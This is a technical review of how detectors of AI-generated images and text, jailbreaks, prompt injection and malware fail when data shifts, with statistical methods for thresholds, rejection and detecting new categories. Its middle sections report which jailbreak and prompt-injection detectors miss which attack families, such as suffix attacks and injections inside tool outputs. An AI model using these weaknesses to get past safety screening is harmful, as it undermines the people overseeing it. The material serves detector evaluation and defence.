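Using the average logit as the threshold works well when half of the images are fake, as in these tests, but it could flag many genuine pictures in a newsroom that receives few fakes. Suppose genuine pictures have logits that are normally distributed around −6 with a standard deviation of 1, and new fakes average −1. With equal numbers of each, the average is −3.5, and a threshold there flags 0.6% of genuine pictures. If only 5% of submissions are fake, the average is −5.75, and the same rule flags 40% of genuine pictures. The version that uses labels avoids this problem, but someone must first identify some of the new fakes.

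The following results are for detectors trained on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Half of each test set is genuine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Detector | Generator in the test | Accuracy, usual threshold | Accuracy, α from labelled images | Accuracy, α from unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | GLIDE | 53.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| RINE | VQDM | 89.0% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| CNNSpot | Midjourney | 55.1% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
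| CNNSpot | VQDM | 50.2% | 51.2% | 40.1% |
| CNNSpot | BigGAN | 50.0% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

RINE's scores separated GLIDE's fakes from genuine pictures nearly perfectly, but its threshold was badly placed. RINE was 99.97% accurate on its training generator, so it probably flagged almost no genuine pictures. If so, its 53.2% accuracy on GLIDE means it caught only about 6.5% of the fakes. With α set from labelled images, it caught at least 94.7%.

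### Scores that no longer separate

On images from VQDM and BigGAN, CNNSpot was close to guessing even with a threshold chosen using labels, so its scores contained almost no usable information. When the threshold was chosen without labels, accuracy dropped to about 40%, which suggests that the fakes tended to score slightly lower than genuine pictures. RINE handled the same two generators well after correction, so the type of failure depends on the detector as well as the generator.

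Thakur and colleagues' results contain both types. They can be told apart because AUROC limits how poor the best threshold can be. Let J be the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate at any threshold. Then

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − J)² / 2

and the best balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2. For the CLIP detector, an AUROC of 0.966 implies that J is at least 0.74, so some threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least 87%, compared with 78% at the threshold it carried over. For ResNet-18, the formula guarantees only 68%, barely more than the 67% it already had.

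Whether an operator can use a better threshold also depends on the false-positive limit. The CLIP detector flagged only 0.2% of human artworks, so an operator with a 5% limit has ample room to lower the threshold. ResNet-18 already flagged 8.2%, so its operator would have to raise the threshold to meet the same limit and accept a detection rate below 42%. Yang and colleagues choose α to reduce the two error rates together, which does not guarantee that either stays within a limit.

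In REALIS, LASTED detected only 12% of Expert fakes despite an AUROC of 0.81, because nearly all images, real and generated, scored below 0.5. This looks like a threshold failure. But averaged over detectors, AUROC fell from 0.87 on the validation split to about 0.75 on the Expert split, and changing the threshold cannot recover that loss.

The generators' release dates help reconcile the two diagnoses. Xu and colleagues grouped 67 generators by date and measured the AUROC of SimplicityPrevails, a detector trained, like RINE in the table above, on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its average was 0.99 for generators from 2023 or earlier, 0.94 for those from 2024, 0.88 for those from the second half of 2025 and 0.79 for the five from 2026. SaySee's average fell much less, from nearly 1.00 to 0.95. The generators in Yang and colleagues' two main benchmarks all date from 2023 or earlier. Strong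 detectors still ranked images from that period well and often needed only a new threshold, but for some of the latest generators the ranking itself has deteriorated.

### RAID and text detectors

Detectors of machine-written text face the same asymmetry, since only human-written text determines the false-positive rate. RAID, a 2024 benchmark by Dugan and colleagues, therefore sets a separate threshold for each detector in each domain, such as news, recipes or poetry, so that the detector flags 5% of the human-written texts in that domain. It then measures how much machine-written text the detector catches at those thresholds.

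This makes comparisons between detectors fair. Without it, a detector could look good by flagging more of everything, as EFFORT did in REALIS. If the results list each generator separately, they also show when a detector is weak on one of them.

RAID's protocol sets a separate threshold for each domain, so it does not show what happens when a threshold from one domain is used in another. Suppose 5% of human-written news articles score above 0.4 on some detector, while 5% of human-written recipes score above 0.7, perhaps because recipes are more formulaic. The protocol would use 0.4 for news and 0.7 for recipes, making the false-positive rate 5% in both. A website that used 0.4 for everything would flag far more than 5% of human-written recipes. If it used 0.7 instead, it would miss every machine-written news article that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

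In SaySee's results on images, a single threshold calibrated on many kinds of real images flagged 1.2% of real images on standard benchmarks and 18.6% of those from the web and social media. Separate thresholds would have flagged 5% of each group. To get the error rates that RAID's protocol promises for text, an operator has to know the domain of every incoming text and have enough human-written examples from each domain. The protocol provides no threshold for a domain that was missing from calibration.

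## What happens to jailbreak and malware detectors when traffic or attack families change?

A security detector's false-positive rate can exceed its budget when people find new uses for chatbots or install new software, and its detection rate can fall when attackers develop new families of attack.

### Thresholds from curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether jailbreak detectors stay within their false-positive budgets when real users write the prompts. Four of the detectors use a language model's internal signals, such as its activations as it processes a prompt. The fifth, windowed perplexity, is a baseline that measures only how improbable the text is. The researchers tested all 20 pairings of the five detectors with four chat models on twelve families of published jailbreaks.

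They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, the same thresholds gave the following false-positive rates.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
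| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could raise the false-positive rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 pairs exceeded that. On WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded 5%, though one was at only 5.2%.

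The size of the calibration set does not explain the overruns. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference. ToxicChat and WildChat both contain real prompts, and thresholds set on either one worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

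Part of the problem for MTK and the linear probe was that Dolly had also supplied some of the benign examples that the detectors use to compute their scores. Other Dolly prompts resemble those examples and get low scores, so a threshold that flags 5% of these prompts is too low for real users. An operator can make the same mistake by calibrating on held-out examples from the source that supplied the training data.

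### After recalibration

Setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat brought its false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its earlier detection rates had depended on a threshold that also flagged many ordinary users. With the new threshold, its average detection rate over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3.

The averages hide large differences between families. The table gives MTK's AUROC for three kinds of attack, followed by its detection rate at the recalibrated threshold.

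| Kind of attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 0.942; 11.4% | 0.918; 0.2% | 0.981; 100% | 0.850; 2.6% |
| Translation | 0.902; 3.4% | 0.975; 75.2% | 0.958; 68.8% | 0.866; 10.8% |
| Template | 0.969; 93.6% | 0.984; 95.6% | 0.925; 10.8% | 0.961; 74.4% |

The detector's AUROC on Llama-2 was 0.942, so a threshold that catches a typical suffix attack also flags roughly 6% of benign prompts. These attacks' scores were close together, so most fell just short of a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts. A threshold that flagged 7.6% would have caught them all.

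The suffix attacks in this test all made the same underlying request, but MTK also did poorly when the requests varied. When Tehabsim and colleagues combined suffixes of this kind with 850 different requests, MTK caught only 11.2% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3.

At a stricter budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. At the same budget, windowed perplexity caught every suffix attack on three of the four models, but its average over all families was at most 17.1%.

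These detection rates may overstate how well the detector would do against an attacker who studies it, because the test used published attacks that nobody had adapted to it. Even without a detector, many jailbreak attempts fail, so the share of attack prompts caught doesn't measure how much harm the detector prevents.

### Changing the reference examples

MTK compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer of the language model, it sorts the references by their distance from the new prompt and finds the k nearest benign ones. It then computes their average position in the sorted list:

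r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ, summing over j from 1 to k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious references closer than the j-th nearest benign one. If no malicious reference is closer than the k-th nearest benign one, r is (k + 1)/2, and each one that is closer raises r. An anomaly detector then checks whether the values of r across the layers follow a pattern typical of benign prompts.

The score therefore measures how unusual a prompt's pattern is, which may not match how malicious the prompt is. On three of the four models, fewer malicious references ranked ahead of the benign neighbours for suffix attacks than for ordinary benign prompts.

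To test how much the choice of references matters, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts that resembled suffix attacks but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. Each time, they refitted the anomaly detector and reset its threshold to a 5% false-positive rate. Each cell gives the detection rate for suffix attacks, followed by the average for the other eleven families.

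| Malicious references | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0%; 61.0% | 0.2%; 78.5% | 43.8%; 47.2% | 1.1%; 56.3% |
| 200 replaced with ordinary malicious prompts | 0.0%; 55.5% | 0.2%; 78.9% | 35.7%; 41.7% | 0.9%; 55.9% |
| 200 replaced with suffix-like prompts | 70.6%; 56.4% | 100%; 72.7% | 32.4%; 9.5% | 100%; 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the suffix-like references raised detection of suffix attacks from almost nothing to 100%, but detection of the other families was six or seven percentage points lower than with the control. On Llama-2, detection of the other families was no lower than with the control. On Mistral, the suffix-like references reduced detection of suffix attacks slightly and detection of the other families drastically.

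Updating such a detector with examples of a newly discovered attack changes the scores of all prompts, including benign ones. An operator who checked only the new attack would have missed the losses on other prompts. Even randomly redrawing the references, with the test prompts unchanged, made Mistral's detection rate for suffix attacks vary from 0% to 100%.

### Prompt-injection detectors inside agents

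AI agents also face prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material the agent reads. Some developers therefore use a detector to screen everything the agent's tools return. These outputs are often lists, database records and short confirmations, which look quite different from the text most detectors were trained on.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen such detectors at their default thresholds on harmless tool outputs from the agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench. False-positive rates ranged from zero to 78.5% on AgentDojo and from zero to 93.1% on τ-bench. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

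These rates understate the effect on users, because one false alarm can stop a whole task. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 tool outputs each. If each output independently had a 30.1% chance of being flagged, about 71% of tasks would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.699^3.5 ≈ 0.71), close to the 69.1% Liu measured.

A detector's false-positive rate on one agent benchmark was a fairly good guide to its false-positive rate on the other, but the same was not true of its detection rate. The next table shows the share of injections that three detectors caught when Liu set each one's threshold to allow 1% false positives. Liu chose each threshold on the benign test data, so a threshold chosen in advance could do worse.

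| Detector | BIPIA (emails, tables and code) | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |

Liu attributes these differences mainly to the form of the training inputs. PIGuard's training data included complete inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs' training data included agent-style inputs, though Liu found no overlap with any of the three benchmarks. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts. When those instructions appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught them no more often than the instructions that were absent from its training data.

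Changing a prompt's format can cause false positives even when its content stays the same. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on unfamiliar subjects, such as medicine and law, separately from changes to a prompt's surface form. The changes in form mainly increased false positives.

### Held-out sources and new prompts

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much random splits overstate performance on new datasets for classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to recognise malicious prompts. The data came from 18 public datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, it fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

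Both kinds of error varied widely by source. With the default threshold, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly when that dataset was held out, but 17.4% of the emails in the Enron collection. It caught 98.9% of one held-out set of malicious prompts and 42.8% of another. Results also depended on the language model. The classifier for Qwen-3.5-2B caught 0% of the first malicious set.

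Many of the datasets are entirely benign or entirely malicious, so a classifier can do well by recognising the dataset instead of the attack. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Seven standard techniques for reducing dependence on the dataset failed to close the gap.

Guardrail models, which screen prompts for a chatbot, can also do much worse on unpublished prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests these models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The new prompts were also harder because they were less openly harmful, so it is unclear how much of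 the drop came from their being unfamiliar.

Abstaining on uncertain cases doesn't catch attacks that a detector confidently labels benign. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three prompt-injection detectors at 1% false positives on one dataset, then applied the same thresholds to others. Miss rates ranged from 1% to 97%. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the detectors labeled the missed attacks benign with an average confidence of at least 99%.

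This measure depends partly on the threshold. If a detector flagged every prompt with at least a 1% probability of attack, every miss would count as at least 99% confident. Still, human reviewers who receive only prompts with middling probabilities would rarely see these attacks.

The usual check on a detector's probabilities can also miss this problem. For one of the detectors, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was only 0.06 over all inputs, most of which were benign, but 0.91 on the attacks alone.

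### Jailbreaks over ten months

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well a detector worked as jailbreaks changed during 2023. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from ten months. They trained the detector on the first month and left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week, using its own decisions about the past week's prompts as labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, detection averaged 99.7%, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector. Retraining on human labels did no better.

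Weekly self-training only works if the detector starts out accurate and attacks change slowly. When it started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, it gave 97.5% detection at 1% false positives, slightly below the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. The pace of change in the dataset is also partly an assumption. Piet and colleagues created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing at random from 76 attack texts, weighted by their popularity on a website, and combining them with different harmful requests. Popular texts therefore recur for months while new ones enter gradually.

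In contrast, the self-trained detector caught only 9% of one kind of automated attack that was absent from the dataset and 12% of another. When a detector misses an attack this often, self-training labels most examples of it as benign and adds them to the training data.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that classifies suspicious prompts by their effect on a language model instead of their wording. It caught 40% and 59% of the two unfamiliar kinds, but on the main dataset it caught only 81.5% of jailbreak attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, partly because it does not flag attempts that fail.

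### New malware and new benign software

A malware detector can exceed its intended false positive rate in the months after training. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of Windows programs and kept the same threshold for the following months. The threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of benign programs, but it flagged 0.35% in one of those later months and 0.62% in another.

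Meanwhile, families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of each month's malware. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. AUROC never fell below 0.998, so an operator watching only AUROC would have missed both problems. On a second dataset, however, detection stayed above 99.8% for four months.

New versions of known malware seem easier to detect than new families. *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark of malicious and benign files, includes 2,709 test files from 75 families that are missing from its training data. Its standard detector detected new versions of familiar families well but did clearly worse on these files.

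An average over many new families can hide families that a detector misses entirely. *VOLTRON* (2025) reports that a method for finding unknown Android malware caught 95.2% of samples from new families, with 2.7% false positives. However, it caught no samples from 7 of the 54 families in the test.

Network attack detectors can be just as uneven. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) held out six attack families in turn and allowed 1% false positives. The best type of detector, a random forest, caught 76.2% of held-out attacks on average, while the worst, a neural network, caught 22.8%. For several families, the same type of detector caught almost every attack or almost none, depending on the random numbers used in training.

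That study also tested two anomaly detectors, which look for departures from normal traffic. At the same false-positive rate, they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of unknown attacks on average, although their AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.90.

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) evaluates systems that monitor how programs and files on a computer interact. After training on one day of activity from a computer whose use kept changing, most of the systems had false-positive rates above 23% during the next week. Some of the wrongly flagged activities were new, but about half of the false positives from two of the systems came from activities that were in the training data but rare. Collecting every category is therefore not enough if some have only a few examples.

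Frequent retraining can also increase false alarms. *CITADEL* (2025) compares its method with an earlier Android detector that learns continually from new labels. On one dataset, the earlier detector increasingly labelled benign apps as malware after 2017. Its miss rate fell almost to zero, so anyone who counted only missed malware would think it was succeeding.

### Rejecting samples that have drifted

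Instead of classifying every program, a malware detector can send unfamiliar ones to an analyst. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, used ideas from conformal prediction for this purpose. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) put the approach on a firmer theoretical footing and introduced Transcendent, a family of faster versions. They work as follows:

1. The classifier predicts whether a program is malware or benign.
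2. A second score measures how poorly the program fits the predicted class.
3. The program's credibility is the share of calibration examples in that class that fit at least as poorly. If 2 of 100 malware examples do, its credibility is 0.02.
4. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, the system rejects the prediction.

Under exchangeability, low credibility is rare for genuine members of the predicted class, which limits how often the system rejects them by mistake. Nothing limits how often it accepts a new family that resembles a known class. For example, *FARM* (2026), which uses a different rejection method, rejected 84% of samples from malware families left out of training, but only 20% of those from vobfus. Vobfus often installs two other families that were in the training data.

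The value of rejection depends on the error rates of both the accepted and the rejected predictions. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) reports counts for both groups. In these two results, the classifiers used simple probability thresholds, and the training and test files came from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Accepted predictions | Of these, wrong | Rejected predictions | Of these, wrong |
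|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 281,122 | 0.03% | 28,878 | 4.8% |
| UCSB | 53,721 | 0.16% | 8,622 | 14.6% |

Rejection removed most of the errors, but on EMBER analysts would have had to check about 20 correct predictions for each wrong one. Yumlembam and colleagues applied a classifier trained on EMBER to UCSB, which consists mostly of malware with compressed or disguised code. Without rejection, the classifier was only 72.2% accurate. When conformal rejection used the classifier's probabilities, the incorrect acceptance rate, their measure of how often wrong predictions get through, was 22.8%. A score that used the uncertainty of ten neural networks reduced this to 16%.

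The longest recent test is less encouraging. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) compared sixteen confidence scores, four of them from Transcendent, for Android malware over 30 months in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. Each classifier received 400 newly labelled apps per month for retraining. For each score, they measured how many of a month's errors were among the 400 predictions it ranked as most uncertain.

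A random choice of 400 apps would have contained 11.7% of the errors on average. The 400 apps selected by each of the sixteen scores contained 17.2% to 30.6%, so a detector that rejected those apps would still accept more than two thirds of the errors. The best Transcendent score caught 26.7% of the errors. At the typical overall error rate of 8.1%, about 6.7% of the predictions it accepted would be wrong, compared with about 18% of those it rejected. About a tenth of the apps were malware, so calling every app benign would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

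An operator has to choose the threshold before the month begins. Herzog and colleagues reset it each month to reject about 400 apps, using the previous six months' scores. They measured the result by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flags that are correct. All four Transcendent scores raised F1 on the accepted apps, by 6.0 to 7.0 points. Nine of the other twelve scores lowered it, because they rejected too many correct detections of malware along with the errors.

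Conformal rejection did not stop the decline over time, however. Without rejection, every classifier, including those paired with Transcendent, lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month. The best Transcendent score's AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones also fell, from 0.71 in the first six months to 0.61 in the last six. On three older datasets, F1 declined only slightly, held steady or improved, so a method that looks stable on one of those may still deteriorate on newer apps.

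## Can a detector recognise that an input belongs to no known category?

A detector can protect its error rate by identifying inputs unlike anything in its data and declining to answer them. A new category would then lower coverage but add few wrong answers. Transcendent, for example, rejects a program that fits its predicted class poorly.

Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection both study this problem. In open-set recognition, a classifier sorts inputs into the classes it was trained on and also has to detect inputs from other classes, such as a stranger's face in a face-recognition system. Out-of-distribution detection is broader and aims to flag any input that comes from a different population than the training data.

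### Low confidence and unfamiliarity

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs divides its probability between those two answers. A blurred photograph of a small furry animal may get 50% for each, although it is the kind of picture the classifier was built for. A photograph of an aeroplane may get 99% for "dog". That figure estimates how likely the picture is to show a dog, assuming it shows either a cat or a dog.

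Selective classification abstains on the blurred animal, and out-of-distribution detection is supposed to catch the aeroplane. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best rule for doing both. Let k be the cost of abstaining on a known input and m the cost of answering a new one, so that the remaining 1 − k − m is the cost of a wrong answer on a known input. The rule is to abstain when

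(1 − k − m)(1 − p) + mρ > k

Here p is the true probability of the most likely known class, and ρ is the frequency of such inputs among new inputs divided by their frequency among known ones. If the input could not have come from the known population, the rule always abstains.

With k = 0.1 and m = 0.3, the rule abstains on any input with p below 0.83, however familiar the input looks. At p = 0.90 it abstains once ρ exceeds 0.13, and at p = 0.99 once ρ exceeds 0.31. Narasimhan and colleagues show that a fixed confidence threshold can make arbitrarily bad decisions because it ignores ρ.

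ρ is hard to determine because it depends on what the new inputs look like. An operator who has data only from known categories can replace it with a general score for unfamiliarity and hope that the score rises for whatever new inputs arrive. An operator with an unlabelled mixture of known and unfamiliar inputs, such as recent traffic, can instead estimate ρ from that mixture.

Narasimhan and colleagues tested both options on a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Half the test pictures came from other datasets. The table gives the weighted error averaged over all rates of abstention, where answering on an unfamiliar picture counts three times as much as a mistake on a familiar one. Lower is better. The mixture in the last column contained pictures from OpenImages, a general photo collection.

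| Unfamiliar test pictures | Confidence alone | Confidence and unfamiliarity score, known data only | Confidence and ρ estimated from a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.307 | 0.205 | 0.315 |
| Textures | 0.344 | 0.264 | 0.292 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 0.338 | 0.324 | 0.182 |

The OpenImages mixture helped greatly with scenes, probably because OpenImages contains many similar pictures, but on house numbers it did slightly worse than confidence alone. When the mixture contained house numbers instead, the house-number result improved, falling to 0.221, even though only 10% of that mixture was unfamiliar, compared with 90% of the OpenImages mixture.

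In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove that this combined task cannot be learned from known-category data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Their method also uses an unlabelled mixture.

### Subtracting the known inputs

An unlabelled mixture can also support a guarantee. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) shows how to use one to set a threshold that catches a promised share of inputs from new categories, or "aliens". Earlier research had controlled only the rate of false alarms on known inputs, according to a longer version of the paper, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022).

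The method needs a clean sample with no aliens, an unlabelled sample that contains some, and an upper bound on the alien share. For the newsroom, the clean sample could be its spring pictures and the mixed sample its June submissions. An anomaly detector trained on clean data gives every picture a score, with higher scores for stranger pictures. The threshold then comes from four steps:

1. For each score x, find the share of clean pictures that score at or below x. Call this F_clean(x).
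2. Find the same share for the mixed sample, F_mixed(x).
3. Subtract the part that known pictures account for. If aliens make up a share ε of the mixed sample, the share of aliens that score at or below x is

F_alien(x) = [F_mixed(x) − (1 − ε)F_clean(x)] / ε

4. Choose the largest x at which F_alien(x) is at most q, the share of aliens the newsroom is willing to miss, and flag every picture that scores above it.

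Suppose that aliens make up a tenth of the June sample (ε = 0.10), and that 90% of the spring pictures and 82% of the June pictures score at or below some threshold. Known pictures at or below the threshold make up 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the June sample, which leaves 0.01 for aliens. That is about 10% of the aliens, so flagging every picture above the threshold would catch the other 90%. It would also flag 10% of known pictures. The method puts no limit on these false alarms, which depend on how well the anomaly score separates the two groups.

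The subtraction requires no labelled aliens, but it magnifies sampling error. If the June figure had been 83% by chance, the estimated share of missed aliens would have doubled to 20%. In general, if both measured shares are within d of their true values, the estimate for the aliens can be off by as much as d(2 − ε)/ε, which is 19d when ε = 0.10.

### How much data the guarantee takes

The theorem turns this magnification into a sample size. Let s be the slack, meaning the extra share of aliens that the newsroom may miss because its samples are finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least 1 − q − s of aliens if each sample contains more than

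n = ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/s)² × [(2 − ε)/ε]²

The logarithm comes from a standard bound on how far a measured distribution can differ from the true one, applied to both samples at once. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm equals 4.37. With s = 0.05, the first two factors multiply to about 874, and the rest depends only on the alien share.

| Alien share of the mixed sample | Points needed in each sample |
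|---|---|
| 50% | about 7,900 |
| 10% | about 315,000 |
| 5% | about 1.3 million |
| 1% | about 35 million |

With q = 0.05, 315,000 samples guarantee that the threshold catches 90% of aliens (inputs that belong to no known category). A newsroom that receives 1,000 pictures a week would need six years to collect that many, and by then the image generators would have changed.

The theorem covers the worst case, so smaller samples may be enough. Liu and colleagues ran simulations with 100 to 10,000 points per sample and a detection target of 95%. Detection often fell below the target when the samples and the alien share were small, and generally met it when they were larger.

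An operator rarely knows ε exactly, but an upper bound is enough if aliens tend to score higher than known inputs. Overestimating ε raises the estimated share of aliens missed, so the operator sets a lower threshold. In the example above, a newsroom that assumed ε = 0.20 would estimate that the same threshold misses 50% of aliens and would choose a lower one. The newsroom would then catch more aliens than promised, but would also flag more known pictures.

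A bound above the true share also reduces the required sample size, because the formula uses the bound. If 5% of the June pictures are aliens and the newsroom assumes 10%, it needs 315,000 points per sample instead of 1.3 million, but it gets more false alarms. When no bound is available, the operator can estimate the share from the data. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators and found several that worked reasonably well, but the theorem does not apply if the estimate is too low.

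Filtering out most inputs from new categories can greatly reduce selective risk, the error rate among the inputs a detector answers. Suppose a detector has coverage of 0.80 and selective risk of 0.05 on known inputs, and its selective risk budget is 10%. If it answers 80% of the inputs from a new category, always wrongly, selective risk exceeds the budget once that category makes up more than 5.3% of traffic. Now suppose a filter catches 90% of the new inputs and also flags 10% of the known ones, regardless of whether the detector would have been right about them. Even if the detector answers every new input that gets through, the new category has to exceed 29% of traffic before selective risk exceeds the budget. The filter also reduces coverage on known inputs from 0.80 to 0.72.

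### Future aliens must resemble the ones in the sample

The guarantee assumes that later aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. They may become more or less common, because the guarantee is about the share of aliens caught. But if the June sample contains one new generator and another appears in August, the guarantee doesn't cover the second. The method therefore applies to a category that is missing from the labelled data but already present in the traffic.

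The distribution of known inputs also has to stay the same. If the spring and June samples differ for some other reason, such as a change in image compression, the subtraction wrongly counts that difference as an effect of aliens.

The two-worlds argument still applies to the filter, because the filter doesn't determine whether an unfamiliar picture is genuine. Pictures from a new phone also count as aliens if the spring sample had none, and a person still has to look at whatever the filter flags.

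### Conformal sets with a "new label" option

An ordinary conformal prediction set can contain only labels that appear in the data, so it is always wrong when the true label is new. If half of future inputs have new labels, the sets' coverage cannot exceed 50%, whatever the target. To handle new labels, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, add a "joker" that stands for every label not yet seen.

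They decide when to include the joker by counting labels that occur exactly once. Suppose a company has 1,999 labelled customer requests, and 99 intents appear only once. If the next request is exchangeable with the others, it is as likely as any of them to be the only one of its kind. The chance that its intent is new is therefore about the share of requests with one-off intents, (99 + 1)/2,000 = 5%. The Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use to judge how many species a survey has missed, uses the same reasoning.

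The company can then split a 10% error budget in two, with 7% for choosing among the known intents and 3% for leaving out the joker:

1. Build an ordinary conformal set from the known intents at the 7% level.
2. Score how closely the new request resembles requests whose intents appear at least twice.
3. Count how many of the 99 one-off requests score at least as high, add one, and divide by 2,000.
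4. Leave out the joker if the result is at most 0.03, which here means that no more than 59 one-off requests look as familiar as the new one. Otherwise include it.

The set can fail in two ways. A known intent may be missing from it, with probability at most 7%, or the intent may be new and the joker absent, with probability at most 3%. Set coverage is therefore at least 90%, if the joker counts as correct for any new label. (The full method can also spend part of the budget on a third option, returning the joker alone when there is strong evidence that the label is new.)

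The guarantee is an average over all requests, so it can hold even if the sets miss every new label. If only 29 intents had appeared exactly once, the result in step 3 could never exceed 30/2,000 = 0.015, and the company would always leave out the joker. Every request with a new intent would get a wrong set, but such requests would be rare enough to stay within the allowed error rate. Xie and colleagues saw this in simulations where new labels were very rare.

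They also tested the method on photographs of celebrities, with a target of 80%. Ordinary sets fell below the target when the labelled sample was small and many test faces were new, while sets with the joker stayed close to it. The guarantee holds at every sample size only if the budget split is fixed in advance. The version they tested chooses the split from the data and then adjusts it for the estimated share of new labels, so its validity rests only on large-sample proofs or experiments. Without that adjustment, the sets were larger and included the joker more often.

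The guarantee still requires exchangeability. It suits a population with many rare labels, where a new label is one that the sample happened to miss. The number of labels that appear only once in data collected in spring cannot predict a generator that a company releases in June. Xie and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

### Watching a stream of attacks

A single odd input is weak evidence of a new category, but a run of them is stronger. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, test whether a stream of jailbreak prompts comes from an attack method the defender already knows. They call each combination of attack method and target model a source.

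For each known source, one method computes a conformal p-value from the target model's internal representation of the prompt. This p-value is essentially the share of that source's calibration prompts that lie at least as far from the source's centre as the new prompt does. Transcendent's credibility has the same form, but it compares a program only with the class the classifier predicted.

A prompt from known source A will usually have a low p-value for known source B, so an alarm at the first low value would go off constantly. Qian and colleagues raise an alarm only when the evidence rules out every known source. Their windowed version, Persist-3, works as follows:

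1. Convert each p-value to −ln p, which is large when the prompt looks wrong for that source.
2. Average this over the last ten prompts, separately for each known source.
3. Take the smallest average, which belongs to the known source that fits best.
4. Raise an alarm if this smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

The other version, SR-DKW, takes the best-fitting source at each prompt and accumulates the evidence over the whole stream. Both thresholds are set using only known sources, under the same two limits. On validation data, an alarm may occur in at most 1% of streams from a single known source and in at most 5% of streams that switch from one known source to another.

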